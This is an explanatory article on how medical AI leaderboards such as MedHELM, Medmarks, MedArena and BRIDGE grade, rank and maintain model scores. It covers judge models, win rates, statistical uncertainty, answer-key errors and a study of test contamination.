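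A very low limit on response length can make a test unreliable. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that asking MedGemma 4B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. The model got 750 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 512 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. But they allowed only 256 tokens, or about 190 words, and counted an answer as wrong if the software could not find a letter in it. On some of the 750 questions, the model may have run out of tokens before it reached its conclusion. The result is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes medical models less accurate.

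Answer extraction is the step in which software finds the model's choice in the model's response. In early runs of Medmarks, the software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. This happened most with small models and medically trained ones, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Warner and colleagues then wrote a more tolerant program. It accepts the letter, the full text of the option or both, searches for phrases such as "the answer is", and is designed to avoid reading "not C" as a choice of C. It can still miss a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

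With another method, the software doesn't use a written answer. It looks up the probability the model gives each of the letters A to D as its next token and takes the most probable letter. This method raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy on the entrance-exam questions from 47.6% to 51.8%.

The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard uses a program from the research group EleutherAI that normally grades multiple-choice questions by the probability a model assigns to each option. The scores its makers copied from papers may be based on written answers, which would be another difference between the rows. Many closed APIs don't reveal these probabilities, so a leaderboard that includes closed models usually has to grade every model on its written answers.

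Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong depends on how it will be used. A paragraph containing the right code fails if billing software needs the code in a fixed format, but is fine if a doctor will read it. A leaderboard can cover both uses by publishing the share of answers the grader could not parse alongside the accuracy.

### The same settings for all, or each model's recommended settings

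Sampling settings such as temperature differ between MedHELM and Medmarks. MedHELM's team set the temperature to 0 for every model. In Medmarks, Warner and colleagues used the settings each model's maker recommends, so temperatures ranged from 0 for MedGemma 27B to 1.0 for GPT-5.1.

Common settings are simple to check, and they prevent a leaderboard's makers from spending more effort on tuning a model they like. They also rule out different settings as the explanation for a gap between two models. But identical settings can still be unfair, as the MedCalc-Bench prompt was to Claude. Developers also tune some models for a particular temperature, and these models may do badly at 0.

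Recommended settings are closer to how customers will run each model, and they give developers no reason to complain that the test handicapped their products. But they also let developers influence their own results. A company can set high reasoning effort as the default and gain a few places while its customers pay for the extra tokens. On Medmarks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the cheaper leading models, largely because their reasoning is so long. Recommendations may also be vague or missing. The makers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 suggest ranges that depend on the task, and the Llama 3 family had no guidance, so Warner and colleagues had to choose.

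The maker's recommended sampling settings are usually the better choice for a hospital, which has little reason to run a model at a temperature its maker advises against. Reasoning effort depends partly on budget, so a leaderboard should test at least two levels where it can, list them as separate rows and show the cost of each. It can then keep the instructions, worked examples and output limit the same for every model, preferably testing more than one prompt.

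### How a judge model turns an answer into a score

Exact matching doesn't work for a discharge summary or a message to a patient, because good answers can use different words. Leaderboards therefore use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Its grades depend on the rubric, on the prompt with instructions for applying the rubric, and on the rule for combining the marks.

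HealthBench has a separate rubric for each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful or unhelpful content. The judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the software divides the reply's total by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric. Suppose that sum is 20. A reply that meets criteria worth 7, 5 and −4 points gets 8/20, or 40%. If a stricter judge decides that the reply doesn't meet the 5-point criterion, it gets 3/20, or 15%.

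MedHELM uses a more general rubric for its 13 open-ended benchmarks. Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, usually rate each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The score is the average of the nine ratings. An answer that every judge rates 2 for accuracy and 5 for completeness and clarity could be dangerous, but it gets 4.0, the same as an answer rated 4 for everything. Clarity also adds little information, since each judge's average rating for it was between 4.74 and 4.97.

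The grading prompt can change what the judge rewards. For one of its benchmarks, Medmarks instructs the judge to ignore style, length and confidence, while MedHELM's prompts include a mark for clarity. An accurate but clumsily worded answer would do better under the Medmarks prompt, even with the same judge.

All three of MedHELM's judges are also on its leaderboard, so they grade their own answers as well as other models'. This hasn't put them on top. DeepSeek R1, which is not a judge, has the best score for communication with patients and ties with o3-mini for writing clinical notes. A smaller bias could still change the order in the middle of the table. Leaderboard maintainers can avoid self-grading by using judges they don't rank, or check for bias by removing each judge's scores for its own answers.

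### What MedHELM's check on its judges can show

To see whether the judges agree with doctors, MedHELM's team asked 20 clinicians to rate 31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions on the same three criteria. The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. It was 0.47 between the judges and the clinicians, and 0.43 on average between pairs of clinicians. The MedHELM paper concludes that the judges agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other.

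With only 56 answers in the sample, the judges could be considerably better than a typical clinician or considerably worse. Their score of 0.47 is calculated as 2r/(1 + r), where r is an ordinary correlation, so it corresponds to an r of about 0.31. If the 56 answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.05 to 0.53, which converts to a score between roughly 0.09 and 0.69. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many answers. The check also doesn't show that the judges are better than BERTScore, a much simpler program that compares an answer's wording with a reference, which scored 0.44 on the same answers.

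The comparison also favoured the judges. At least two clinicians rated each answer, and the team compared the judges with the clinicians' average. It measured agreement among clinicians by comparing individuals with each other. An average is less erratic than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with.

The check gives some evidence that the judges' marks are not random. It can't show whether the judges are too generous, because the team first adjusted all ratings to remove differences in strictness. It covers two of the 13 open-ended benchmarks, and it doesn't test whether the judges rank models in the same order as doctors would, which is the most important question for a leaderboard. Testing that would require clinicians to rate several models' answers to the same questions, on each type of task.

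### Why a new grader makes HealthBench a different measurement

OpenAI's original HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. In Medmarks, Warner and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. They kept the conversations and the physicians' criteria, but GPT-5 mini may be stricter or more lenient about whether a reply meets a criterion, so equally good models could score 60% with one judge and 55% with the other. The NYU team that compared general models with clinical tools used a majority vote of three judges. HealthBench scores from OpenAI, Medmarks and NYU are therefore not directly comparable.

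Warner and colleagues don't report how far this change moved the scores. In the MedHELM paper, the average accuracy rating ranged from 3.910 to 4.355 depending on the judge. That spread is 11% of the 1-to-5 scale, larger than many gaps between neighbouring models. The ranking was steadier across the seven combinations of judges that MedHELM's team tried. The results correlated at more than 0.85 on average, and the best and worst models stayed the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

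The paper describes testing seven three-judge combinations, but no pool of judges yields exactly seven groups of three. Three judges yield seven combinations if singles and pairs count, so the team probably used only subsets of the original jury. If so, the test doesn't show what would happen with a judge from outside that jury.

A judge can also be good at one kind of grading and bad at another. Before choosing theirs, Warner and colleagues had people blindly compare the candidates' grades on the answers where the candidates disagreed most. GPT-5 mini did best overall. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was an excellent judge on most tasks, but it gave far too many high marks when the prompt asked for a number, so the team used Grok 4.1 Fast for those benchmarks. They preferred the smaller GPT-5 nano for one benchmark, which the paper calls MedCaseReasoning in some places and MedExQA in another, so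 anyone repeating the work would have to check the code.

Using one judge for every model keeps comparisons within a leaderboard consistent, unless the judge is biased towards certain models. On Medmarks' open-ended benchmarks, three of the top four entries are OpenAI models, and an OpenAI model helped to grade nearly all of the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the automatically graded set but eighth on the open-ended one. These rankings may reflect bias in the grading, or OpenAI's models may write better long answers. Grading the same answers again with judges from other companies would help to show which explanation is right.

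A leaderboard that changes its judge model should regrade every entry with the new one. Otherwise, a new entry could rank higher because its grader was more generous. If the leaderboard has stored the answers and the provider hasn't retired the old judge, it can have both judges grade all the answers and publish both sets of scores.

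## Turning scores into ranks, and how much of the order is noise

A leaderboard ranks models by combining their scores, one for each model on each benchmark. The MedHELM paper has 333 such scores. The method of combining them can decide which model comes first, even if every score is correct. Chance can also decide it, because another set of equally good questions would have given slightly different scores.

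### Averages and win rates

The simplest summary is the plain mean of a model's scores over all benchmarks, called the macro-average:

macro-average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D) / D

Here s₁ is the score on the first benchmark and D is the number of benchmarks. Each benchmark counts equally, so a question in a small set counts for more than one in a large set. Medmarks' automatically graded sets range from 100 to 12,800 questions, so in a macro-average a question from the smallest would count 128 times as much as one from the largest.

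Averages are awkward when benchmarks use different scales, since a gap of 0.05 can be trivial on one and large on another. A win rate only counts which model scored higher. With M models on the board:

win rate = average over benchmarks of (number of models beaten) / (M − 1)

Leaderboards treat ties differently. In an earlier version of the MedHELM paper, with 35 benchmarks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) count a tie as a win for both models. Warner and colleagues give each model half a win. They also weight each benchmark by the logarithm of its size, so the benchmark with 12,800 questions counts about twice as much as the one with 100.

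A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one. On EHRSHOT, a MedHELM benchmark for predicting whether a patient will have some medical event, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.22 and o3-mini scored 0.64. This counts as one loss in DeepSeek R1's win rate, and the two models have the same win rate overall. The macro-average includes the full gap, which explains more than half of o3-mini's lead in macro-average (0.77 to 0.75).

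### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

A model's win rate depends on which other models are on the board. Suppose three models have these scores on five benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 80 | 78 | 70 |
| 4 and 5 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

If the leaderboard lists only A and B, A wins three of the five comparisons and leads with a win rate of 0.6 to B's 0.4. When C is added, A beats it on three benchmarks and loses on two, so A has six wins out of ten and stays at 0.6. B beats C on all five and now has seven wins out of ten. B therefore leads by 0.7 to 0.6, although A's and B's benchmark scores haven't changed. B has the higher macro-average in both cases, 78.8 to A's 76.

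The published scores in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* show a milder version of this. Across all nine models, R1 and o3-mini tie with a win rate of 0.66. A recount with only the top four, using scores rounded to two decimals, gives R1 about 0.57, o3-mini 0.53 and the two Claude models 0.45 each. The tie disappears because more of o3-mini's wins than R1's came against the five weaker models.

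The choice of benchmarks matters in the same way. In the version by Bedi and colleagues, R1 led o3-mini by 0.66 to 0.64. The journal version added two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and o3-mini tied with R1 because it had the best score on both.

Near-copies of one model can distort a win rate further. Medmarks' 71 entries include two versions of Qwen3 30B-A3B, with four copies of each, so a model that beats them all on a benchmark gets eight wins.

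A leaderboard that uses win rates should also publish the head-to-head results, or measure every model against a fixed panel of opponents. Readers shouldn't compare win rates from two leaderboards, or from the same leaderboard before and after it added models.

### Ratings from clinicians' votes

MedArena collects votes from clinicians instead of scores. American clinicians sign in through Doximity, a professional network that links accounts to licensed clinicians, or with their national provider number. Clinicians elsewhere supply credentials that the site doesn't verify. For each question, the site picks two models at random and hides their names. Voters can prefer one, declare a tie or reject both. By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so each pair had about 24 votes on average.

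Wu and colleagues turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Software finds the model strengths that make the votes most probable, then rescales them around 1,000. Because the fit accounts for which opponents each model faced, o3-mini rates slightly above Llama 3.3, even though it won 35% of its votes and Llama 3.3 won 38%. The team also computes Elo ratings, the system used in chess. These change slightly after every vote, so they depend on the order in which votes arrive. The two sets of ratings correlate at 0.95.

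The team estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. The software draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval.

On MedArena, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads with a score of 1128, and GPT-4o (2024-11-20) has 1103. If MedArena uses the usual scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, clinicians would prefer Gemini about 54% of the time. The p-value for the gap is 0.149, so the votes aren't enough to tell which model is better. The order reverses when the team adjusts for presentation features such as length, lists and bold text, with GPT-4o leading 1110 to 1093.

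The paper isn't consistent about the order either. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second in the abstract but missing from the main table, apparently for lack of votes. In an April 2025 post, Wu and colleagues ranked GPT-4o second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third, with over 1,200 votes counted. The paper's text describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the lowest-rated model, but Gemini 1.5 Flash is below it in the table.

### How far a score can move by chance

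The US part of MedQA has 12,723 questions, split into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Warner and colleagues list 1,270 test questions, which looks like rounding.

Suppose a model answers 95% of 1,273 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions examiners could have set, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273), or about 0.61 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 points.

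It's tempting to check whether the intervals of two models overlap, but this wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. McNemar's test, the paired test from the comparison of GPT-4 versions, makes use of that:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only the first model got right, and c is the number that only the second got right. Suppose two models' scores differ by one point, and only one of the models is right on 6% of the questions. That is about 77 questions, with b = 45 and c = 32. Then z = 13/√77, or about 1.5, and p is about 0.14.

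At the assumed 6% rate of disagreement, the gap has to reach about 1.4 points to pass the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a true one-point gap four times out of five would take about 4,700 questions. Weaker models probably disagree more. Figures from Bedi and colleagues imply that an average pair of MedHELM's models disagreed on about 12% of HeadQA's questions. If the rate on MedQA were also 12%, z for a one-point gap would be only 1.0.

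Answers also vary between runs because of sampling and server load. Repeating the test reduces this error, but not the error from having a limited number of questions. If a model always gets 90% of MedQA right and gets the other 10% right half the time, one run gives a margin of error of 1.2 points. Averaging more runs can reduce that only to 0.8. A leaderboard that pooled three runs as if they were 3,819 separate questions would report a margin of 0.7, which is below that limit.

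The variation between runs is a poor substitute for a confidence interval. On M-ARC with a fixed answer order, scores varied by only two or three points between runs, but a score near 50% on its 100 questions has a sampling margin of about 10 points.

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 clinical calculators, and a model that uses the wrong formula for a calculator will tend to miss all 20 of its questions. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation within the group. If ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 4.8, and the 1,100 questions would give only as much information as about 230 independent ones. The margin for a score near 50% would grow from 3.0 to 6.5 points.

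The correction matters if a hospital wants to know how a model would do with other calculators. A leaderboard can make it by having the bootstrap draw whole calculators instead of single questions. On MedArena, a few clinicians cast many of the votes, so the bootstrap should draw clinicians instead of single votes.

### Many comparisons, ties and ranges of ranks

Some model will always come first on a leaderboard, even if all are equally good. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 95% on MedQA-style questions and make their mistakes independently, the top score will average about 0.9 points above 95% and the bottom score about 0.9 points below it, a gap of nearly two points from chance alone.

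Testing every pair doesn't solve this by itself. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equal, a 5% threshold would still flag about two pairs on average. Medmarks' 71 entries make 2,485 pairs, which would produce about 124 false alarms if all the entries were equal. Holm's correction reduces the risk of false alarms. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

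*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* follows this approach. Three reviewers ranked the recommendations of five systems on 50 clinical scenarios. An overall test, based on the rankings for each scenario, first showed that the systems differed (p < 0.0001). Pairwise tests with Holm's correction then showed that the top system, HopeAI, beat several of the others, so its top place looks secure.

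MedArena's table gives nine p-values, each comparing a model with the next one down. Only the p-value for second and third place, 0.047, is below 0.05. Holm's correction would require the smallest of the nine to be below about 0.0056, so none of the gaps is significant after correction. Models further apart can still differ clearly, which the ranges of ranks below, calculated from MedArena's intervals, can show. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose whole interval lies below its own.

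| Model on MedArena | Rating | 95% interval | Place in the table | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093–1173 | 1 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074–1138 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1021 | 983–1064 | 3 | 3–8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959–1056 | 4 | 3–8 |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1040 | 5 | 3–8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1041 | 6 | 3–9 |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1033 | 7 | 3–9 |
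| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 952 | 899–1008 | 8 | 3–10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 9 | 8–10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541–943 | 10 | 6–10 |

A clinician can learn from this that two models did best and that the votes hardly separate the next six. Non-overlapping intervals are a strict standard, so some ranges may be wider than necessary. A board with the underlying data can do better:

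1. Draw a new set of questions or votes at random, keeping related ones together and using the same draw for every model.
2. Recompute all the scores and the whole ranking.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and print the middle 95% of each model's ranks.
4. Give two models the same place if a paired test, corrected for the number of comparisons, can't separate them.

### Are MedHELM's differences statistically meaningful?

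The MedHELM paper has two models at 0.66 and two at 0.63. It states that a power analysis confirmed that the differences between models are "statistically meaningful rather than due to random variation". A power analysis can't confirm this, because it doesn't look at whether the observed differences are large enough. It gives a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a test of a certain size would usually catch:

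minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

Here n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores on the same question. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The actual gaps still need to be compared with this minimum for each benchmark.

Bedi and colleagues list the minimum for each of their 35 benchmarks. On HeadQA it is 0.030, and four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and the two Claudes) are within 0.02 of each other, so they are effectively tied. The same is true of five models on Medbullets, a smaller set of exam-style questions, where the minimum is 0.079 and the five score between 0.61 and 0.66.

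In the journal's rounded scores, the gap between R1 and o3-mini clearly exceeds the minimum on 17 benchmarks. R1 is ahead on nine of them and o3-mini on eight. For example, R1 did better at answering questions about medication (0.90 to 0.84), and o3-mini at spotting errors in clinical text (0.69 to 0.59). The paper's claim therefore holds for many single benchmarks, but the two models' strengths nearly cancel out in the overall ranking. A hospital with one task in mind would learn more from the benchmark closest to that task than from the overall tie at 0.66.

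None of this gives an error margin for the win rates. The paper describes the table's "Win s.d." column as a measure of how consistently a model wins, not as an error margin. One way to get a margin is to treat the 37 benchmarks as a sample of those the team might have chosen. Calculated this way from the rounded scores, the margin is about 0.10 either way for R1's win rate and about 0.14 for its 0.03 lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

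If other pairs have similar margins, another comparable set of benchmarks could put any of the top five models first, including GPT-4o at 0.58. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.43, would very probably stay below the leaders. This is a rough guide because the team didn't pick its benchmarks at random. The ranking is less uncertain for someone who cares only about these 37 tasks.

### Medmarks' two rankings

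Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks first of 71 entries on the Medmarks tasks that software can check, but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones. Part of the difference could come from the different sets of models, but when the same 12 models are ranked on both kinds of task, Gemini still drops from first to eighth, GPT-5.2 rises from fourth to first, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.55.

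Gemini's exact place on the open-ended tasks is uncertain, because the models from sixth to ninth have win rates between 0.50 and 0.45. But the leader has 0.64, and chance seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. The tasks or the judges probably explain most of Gemini's drop between the two rankings. Averaging the rankings would hide that drop, and a hospital that wants help answering patients has more reason to look at the open-ended ranking.

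Warner and colleagues report no intervals for their win rates, but the compressed copies of one model suggest how large the noise is. On the checkable tasks, Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking has a win rate of 0.5587, and its two 8-bit copies have 0.5591 and 0.5601. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve it, so differences of about 0.001 are within the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in fourth place, leads GPT-5.2, in fifth, by 0.0022, which is hardly more. The copies show only the variation between runs, and the margin would be wider for a new set of questions.

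By the paper's formula, Gemini's win rate of 0.663 means that on a typical benchmark it beats about 46 of the other 70 entries and comes about 25th. That would be strange for the overall winner, particularly as the list includes many small models. The software may use a different rule, such as comparing models question by question and counting ties as half a win. The paper also gives two win rates for the medical model AntAngelMed, 0.489 and 0.552. The higher one puts it 20th, and the lower would put it around 41st. Until someone recomputes the table from the stored scores, the broad order is more reliable than the exact win rates.

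### When every model scores near the top

The models in the MedHELM paper scored from 75% to 92% on MedQA, a range still wide enough to rank them. The scores of 2026 models are much closer together. In the NYU comparison of general models with clinical tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 13 of 500 MedQA questions (97.4% correct) and GPT-5.2 missed 29 (94.2% correct).

That gap is probably not due to chance. Exactly one of the two models was correct on at least 16 and at most 42 questions, so z is between 2.5 and 4.0. But the ranking depends on a net difference of 16 questions, and the next model can beat Gemini by at most 13 questions.

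Ratings by clinicians can reach a ceiling too. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, physicians rated answers to cases from Kenya in 11 respects, such as agreement with guidelines and risk of harm. All five models had an estimated chance above 90% of a high rating in every respect, with overlapping intervals, so the ratings barely distinguished one model from another. They did distinguish the models from clinicians, whose answers had only an 11% chance of a high rating for not leaving out critical information.

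Very hard tests also separate models poorly, so a benchmark ranks models best when it is neither too hard nor too easy for the models on the board. On MedXpertQA, whose questions have about ten options, the large models in Medmarks average about 29% and the tiny ones about 15%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. On the easy part of MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes, the same groups average 94.5% and 41.4%, a much wider gap.

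As scores approach 100%, faulty questions make up a growing share of models' remaining errors. A practising physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found MedQA questions that nobody can answer as written. One asks about a photograph of a patient's nails and another about an ECG, but neither image is in the dataset. A third refers to a missing summary. In MedMCQA, one question asks for the concentration of an eye drug and offers four numbers without units. The paper gives no error rate for either dataset.

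If the answer key were wrong for 2% of MedQA's test questions, or about 25, a model with perfect medical knowledge would score 98%. Any higher score, including a perfect score advertised by a vendor, would take luck or contamination.

A few errors in the answer key can also reverse a close ranking. In the example with 77 disagreements, the first model leads by 45 to 32. Suppose that on seven of its 45 wins, or about half a percent of the test, the key is wrong and the second model's answer is correct. Correcting the key moves those seven wins to the second model, which then leads by 39 to 38.

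Faulty reference answers may matter less on open-ended tasks. MedHELM used a model to flag reference answers that relied on information missing from the prompt, and removing them did not change the model rankings. Its judges use the reference only when needed, whereas exact matching depends on it entirely.

If clinicians correct a leaderboard's answer key by reviewing only the questions that the leading model missed, the corrections can only help that model. They should review all the questions on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest, without seeing which model gave which answer. The leaderboard's maintainers can then drop the unanswerable questions and regrade every model with the corrected key.

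## Running a public leaderboard over time

Removing faulty questions changes every score on a leaderboard, even if the models stay the same. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on four medical question sets, then had a newer model audit the answer keys for the questions that caused the most trouble. It flagged 125 of the 3,076 questions. Without them, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points, but the order stayed the same apart from a tie between two DeepSeek models. Someone comparing the two sets of scores without knowing about the audit would think all twelve models had improved.

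Numbered releases prevent that mistake, because readers can see which version of the test a score belongs to. Publishing them is one of seven jobs that a maintainer has to keep doing:

| Job | How neglect shows on the page |
|---|---|
| Admit models | Well-known current models are missing, and no rule explains why |
| Run them | Rows have no run date, or some cells are empty |
| Check the outputs | A model scores far below similar models on one task |
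| Publish a numbered release | The scores differ from an older copy with the same version number |
| Correct errors | The page has no list of corrections |
| Mark retired models | Models that nobody can use look the same as current ones |
| Add or withdraw tests | The overall score covers different tests than before, without a notice, or most models score near 100% |

### Admitting, running and checking models

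According to Harvard Medical School's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), developers can either run the test cases themselves and send in the outputs, or send a link to the model and ask the BRIDGE team to run it. The team warns that it may not have the computing power to test every proposed model. Submitted outputs save the team money, but a file of answers doesn't prove which model produced them or how many attempts it took. A leaderboard that accepts such files should label those rows and re-run a sample of the cases.

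ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, a benchmark of potential harm in medical advice, avoids this problem. The network is led by doctors at Stanford and Harvard and runs the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. Vendors submit an API endpoint, which the leaderboard's software tests automatically. ARISE therefore receives each answer directly, though it can't see which model is behind the endpoint.

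New models should be tested with the same software as the old ones, but the software changes over time. In June 2026 MedHELM was an extension of Stanford's general testing package and ran only on Python 3.10. By 16 September it had its own package, whose instructions install Python 3.12. These changes may not have affected any scores. To check, a maintainer can re-run the same open-weight model for every release. If its score moves by more than the usual variation between runs, the older rows need rechecking.

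Checking the outputs mostly means looking for odd scores and reading the answers behind them. In a July 2026 copy of BRIDGE's table, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.94 on the MTS task, while the other models in the top 16 score between 14.92 and 42.01. The model may be bad at this task, or the software may have failed to extract its answers.

BRIDGE's overall score is the plain average of 87 tasks. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 32 on MTS, about the average for the other 15 models, its overall score would be 0.3 higher. That would move it from seventh place to sixth, because the model above it leads by only 0.01. Google has since retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, so nobody can rerun it to check the MTS score, but BRIDGE's team can still read the original answers if it kept them.

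### Releases, corrections and retired models

Anyone can download MedHELM's results and open a past release on their own computer. CRFM's guide explains how, using release 2.0.0 as its example, and the leaderboard's website lists all releases. A hospital can therefore look up the table that a vendor quoted last year.

BRIDGE has a dated log instead. The log begins with version 1.0.0 and 54 models on 28 April 2025, and each of the eight later entries gives the number of models added. This is enough to reconstruct an older ranking, as long as the team hasn't changed any old scores. Each model's average is independent of the other models, so a reader can just remove the models added later. On a leaderboard that uses win rates, the reader would also have to recalculate the scores.

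Besides a log of additions, readers need to know, for each correction, what was wrong, which rows changed and in which release. Small boards can do this well. Cortico's safety board has a version number, 0.3, and links to an archive. It also includes a note that none of its 900 synthetic patients has an exact duplicate in two of the three parts of the source dataset, and that nobody searched the third.

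Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash rank seventh and eighth in BRIDGE's July table, although Google had already retired both. The table lists each model's licence and size but not its retirement date, so a hospital could spend time considering a model it can't use. Deleting the rows would be worse, because readers could no longer compare these models with newer ones. It would be better to keep the rows and add the retirement dates.

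Adding benchmarks to a leaderboard can make its old and new overall scores incomparable. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* covers 20 benchmarks and 46 models, and the suite has since grown to 30 benchmarks and 61 models. MedHELM's maintainers are asking users whether to add HealthBench, which would have the same effect.

A maintainer also has to decide when a test is too easy. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main analysis, all twelve models correctly answered the same 52% of MedQA questions and the same 33% of MedBullets questions, so those questions did not help rank them. Maintainers can remove a saturated test from the overall ranking but keep it on the page as a check on new models.

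### Is the board still active?

Readers often have to work out from indirect signs when a board last changed:

| Board | Latest sign of upkeep | Can readers see older results? |
|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | New software package on 16 September 2026 | Yes, by release number |
| BRIDGE | Four models added on 8 April 2026 (July copy) | Partly, by deleting later additions |
| Medmarks | A 2026 paper on the larger suite | The post about v0.1 is still online |
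| Cortico's MedSafe-Dx | Results for Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model | The page links to an archive |

None of these signs is perfect. New MedHELM software, for instance, doesn't mean anyone has tested new models. BRIDGE added 39 models in just over four months after its launch but only 14 in the next seven. The July copy had no newer entry and didn't show whether the team was between updates or had stopped.

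Hugging Face avoided this uncertainty when it retired its general-purpose Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. The team announced the decision, explained that the tests were becoming outdated, and left the results online to browse and download. Anyone who closes a medical leaderboard should also say so at the top of the page, because readers can mistake an old ranking without a date for current advice.

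### Open and private test items

Anyone can check a score on open test items, but the items can also end up in a model's training data. Private items are less likely to leak, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test. Boards use several arrangements between these extremes:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can check a score |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions and answers | Medmarks, and MedHELM's 16 public benchmarks | Anyone |
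| Open questions, answers held back | BRIDGE-Open, the open subset of BRIDGE | Anyone can run a model, but the maintainers grade it |
| Access on application | MedHELM's 7 gated benchmarks | Researchers with approval |
| Private | MedHELM's 14 private benchmarks | Authorised members of the organisation that holds the data |

Withholding the test answers gives only limited protection. BRIDGE publishes five solved examples for each open task and releases the test cases without answers. But the original datasets are all either open or available on reasonable request, so a determined developer could find many of the answers there.

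Researchers may also avoid a test that they can't grade themselves. The official test answers for MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam set, are private, so researchers have to submit their results to get a score. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead used 1,000 questions from another part of the dataset, whose answers are public.

Medmarks uses only open data, and part of it, Medmarks-T, can be used to train models. This is useful to developers, but leaderboard operators have to keep the training and test items strictly apart and ask which models have trained on that subset.

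Testing a closed model through an API sends even private questions to its provider, so NOHARM asked vendors not to store them. Private questions can also become outdated or contain errors that outsiders can't find.

A mix of open and private items gives a maintainer some protection against both problems. If one model does much better on the open items than its private score suggests, and other models don't, contamination is a likely explanation. NOHARM did this kind of check by comparing published and unpublished cases. Outsiders can verify the results on the open items, but they have to trust the private results.

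### The November 2026 study of contamination

Nananukul and Kejriwal mainly tried to find out how much of a model's score comes from having seen the questions before. They tested 14 models from six companies in September 2026 and used 12 of them for most of the analysis. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets.

The models first answered all 3,076 questions in the usual multiple-choice format. They then answered without the options, except on PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. In the third test, each model was given only the options and had to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the reconstructed question tested the same thing as the original. The reasoning was that a model that can reconstruct a question was probably trained on it.

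The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the worst 9.3%. Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct:

| Average accuracy | Questions the model reconstructed | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| With answer options | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Without answer options | 62.9% | 48.4% |

This pattern suggests contamination, but easy questions could also produce it. If the options are four well-known drugs for one disease, a model with good medical knowledge can guess the question from them and will probably answer it correctly too.

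The paper's checks mostly support this second explanation. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that the model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither rater found a distinctive detail from an original question. This is a weak check, because the prompt told the models not to invent patient details.

In another check, the models saw the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete it. Naming the dataset made almost no difference to how closely the completions matched the originals, with average scores of 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100. Nearly word-for-word completions were rare, at 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 without it.

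Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared different models on the same question, which controls for question difficulty. In this comparison, models that could reconstruct a question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43).

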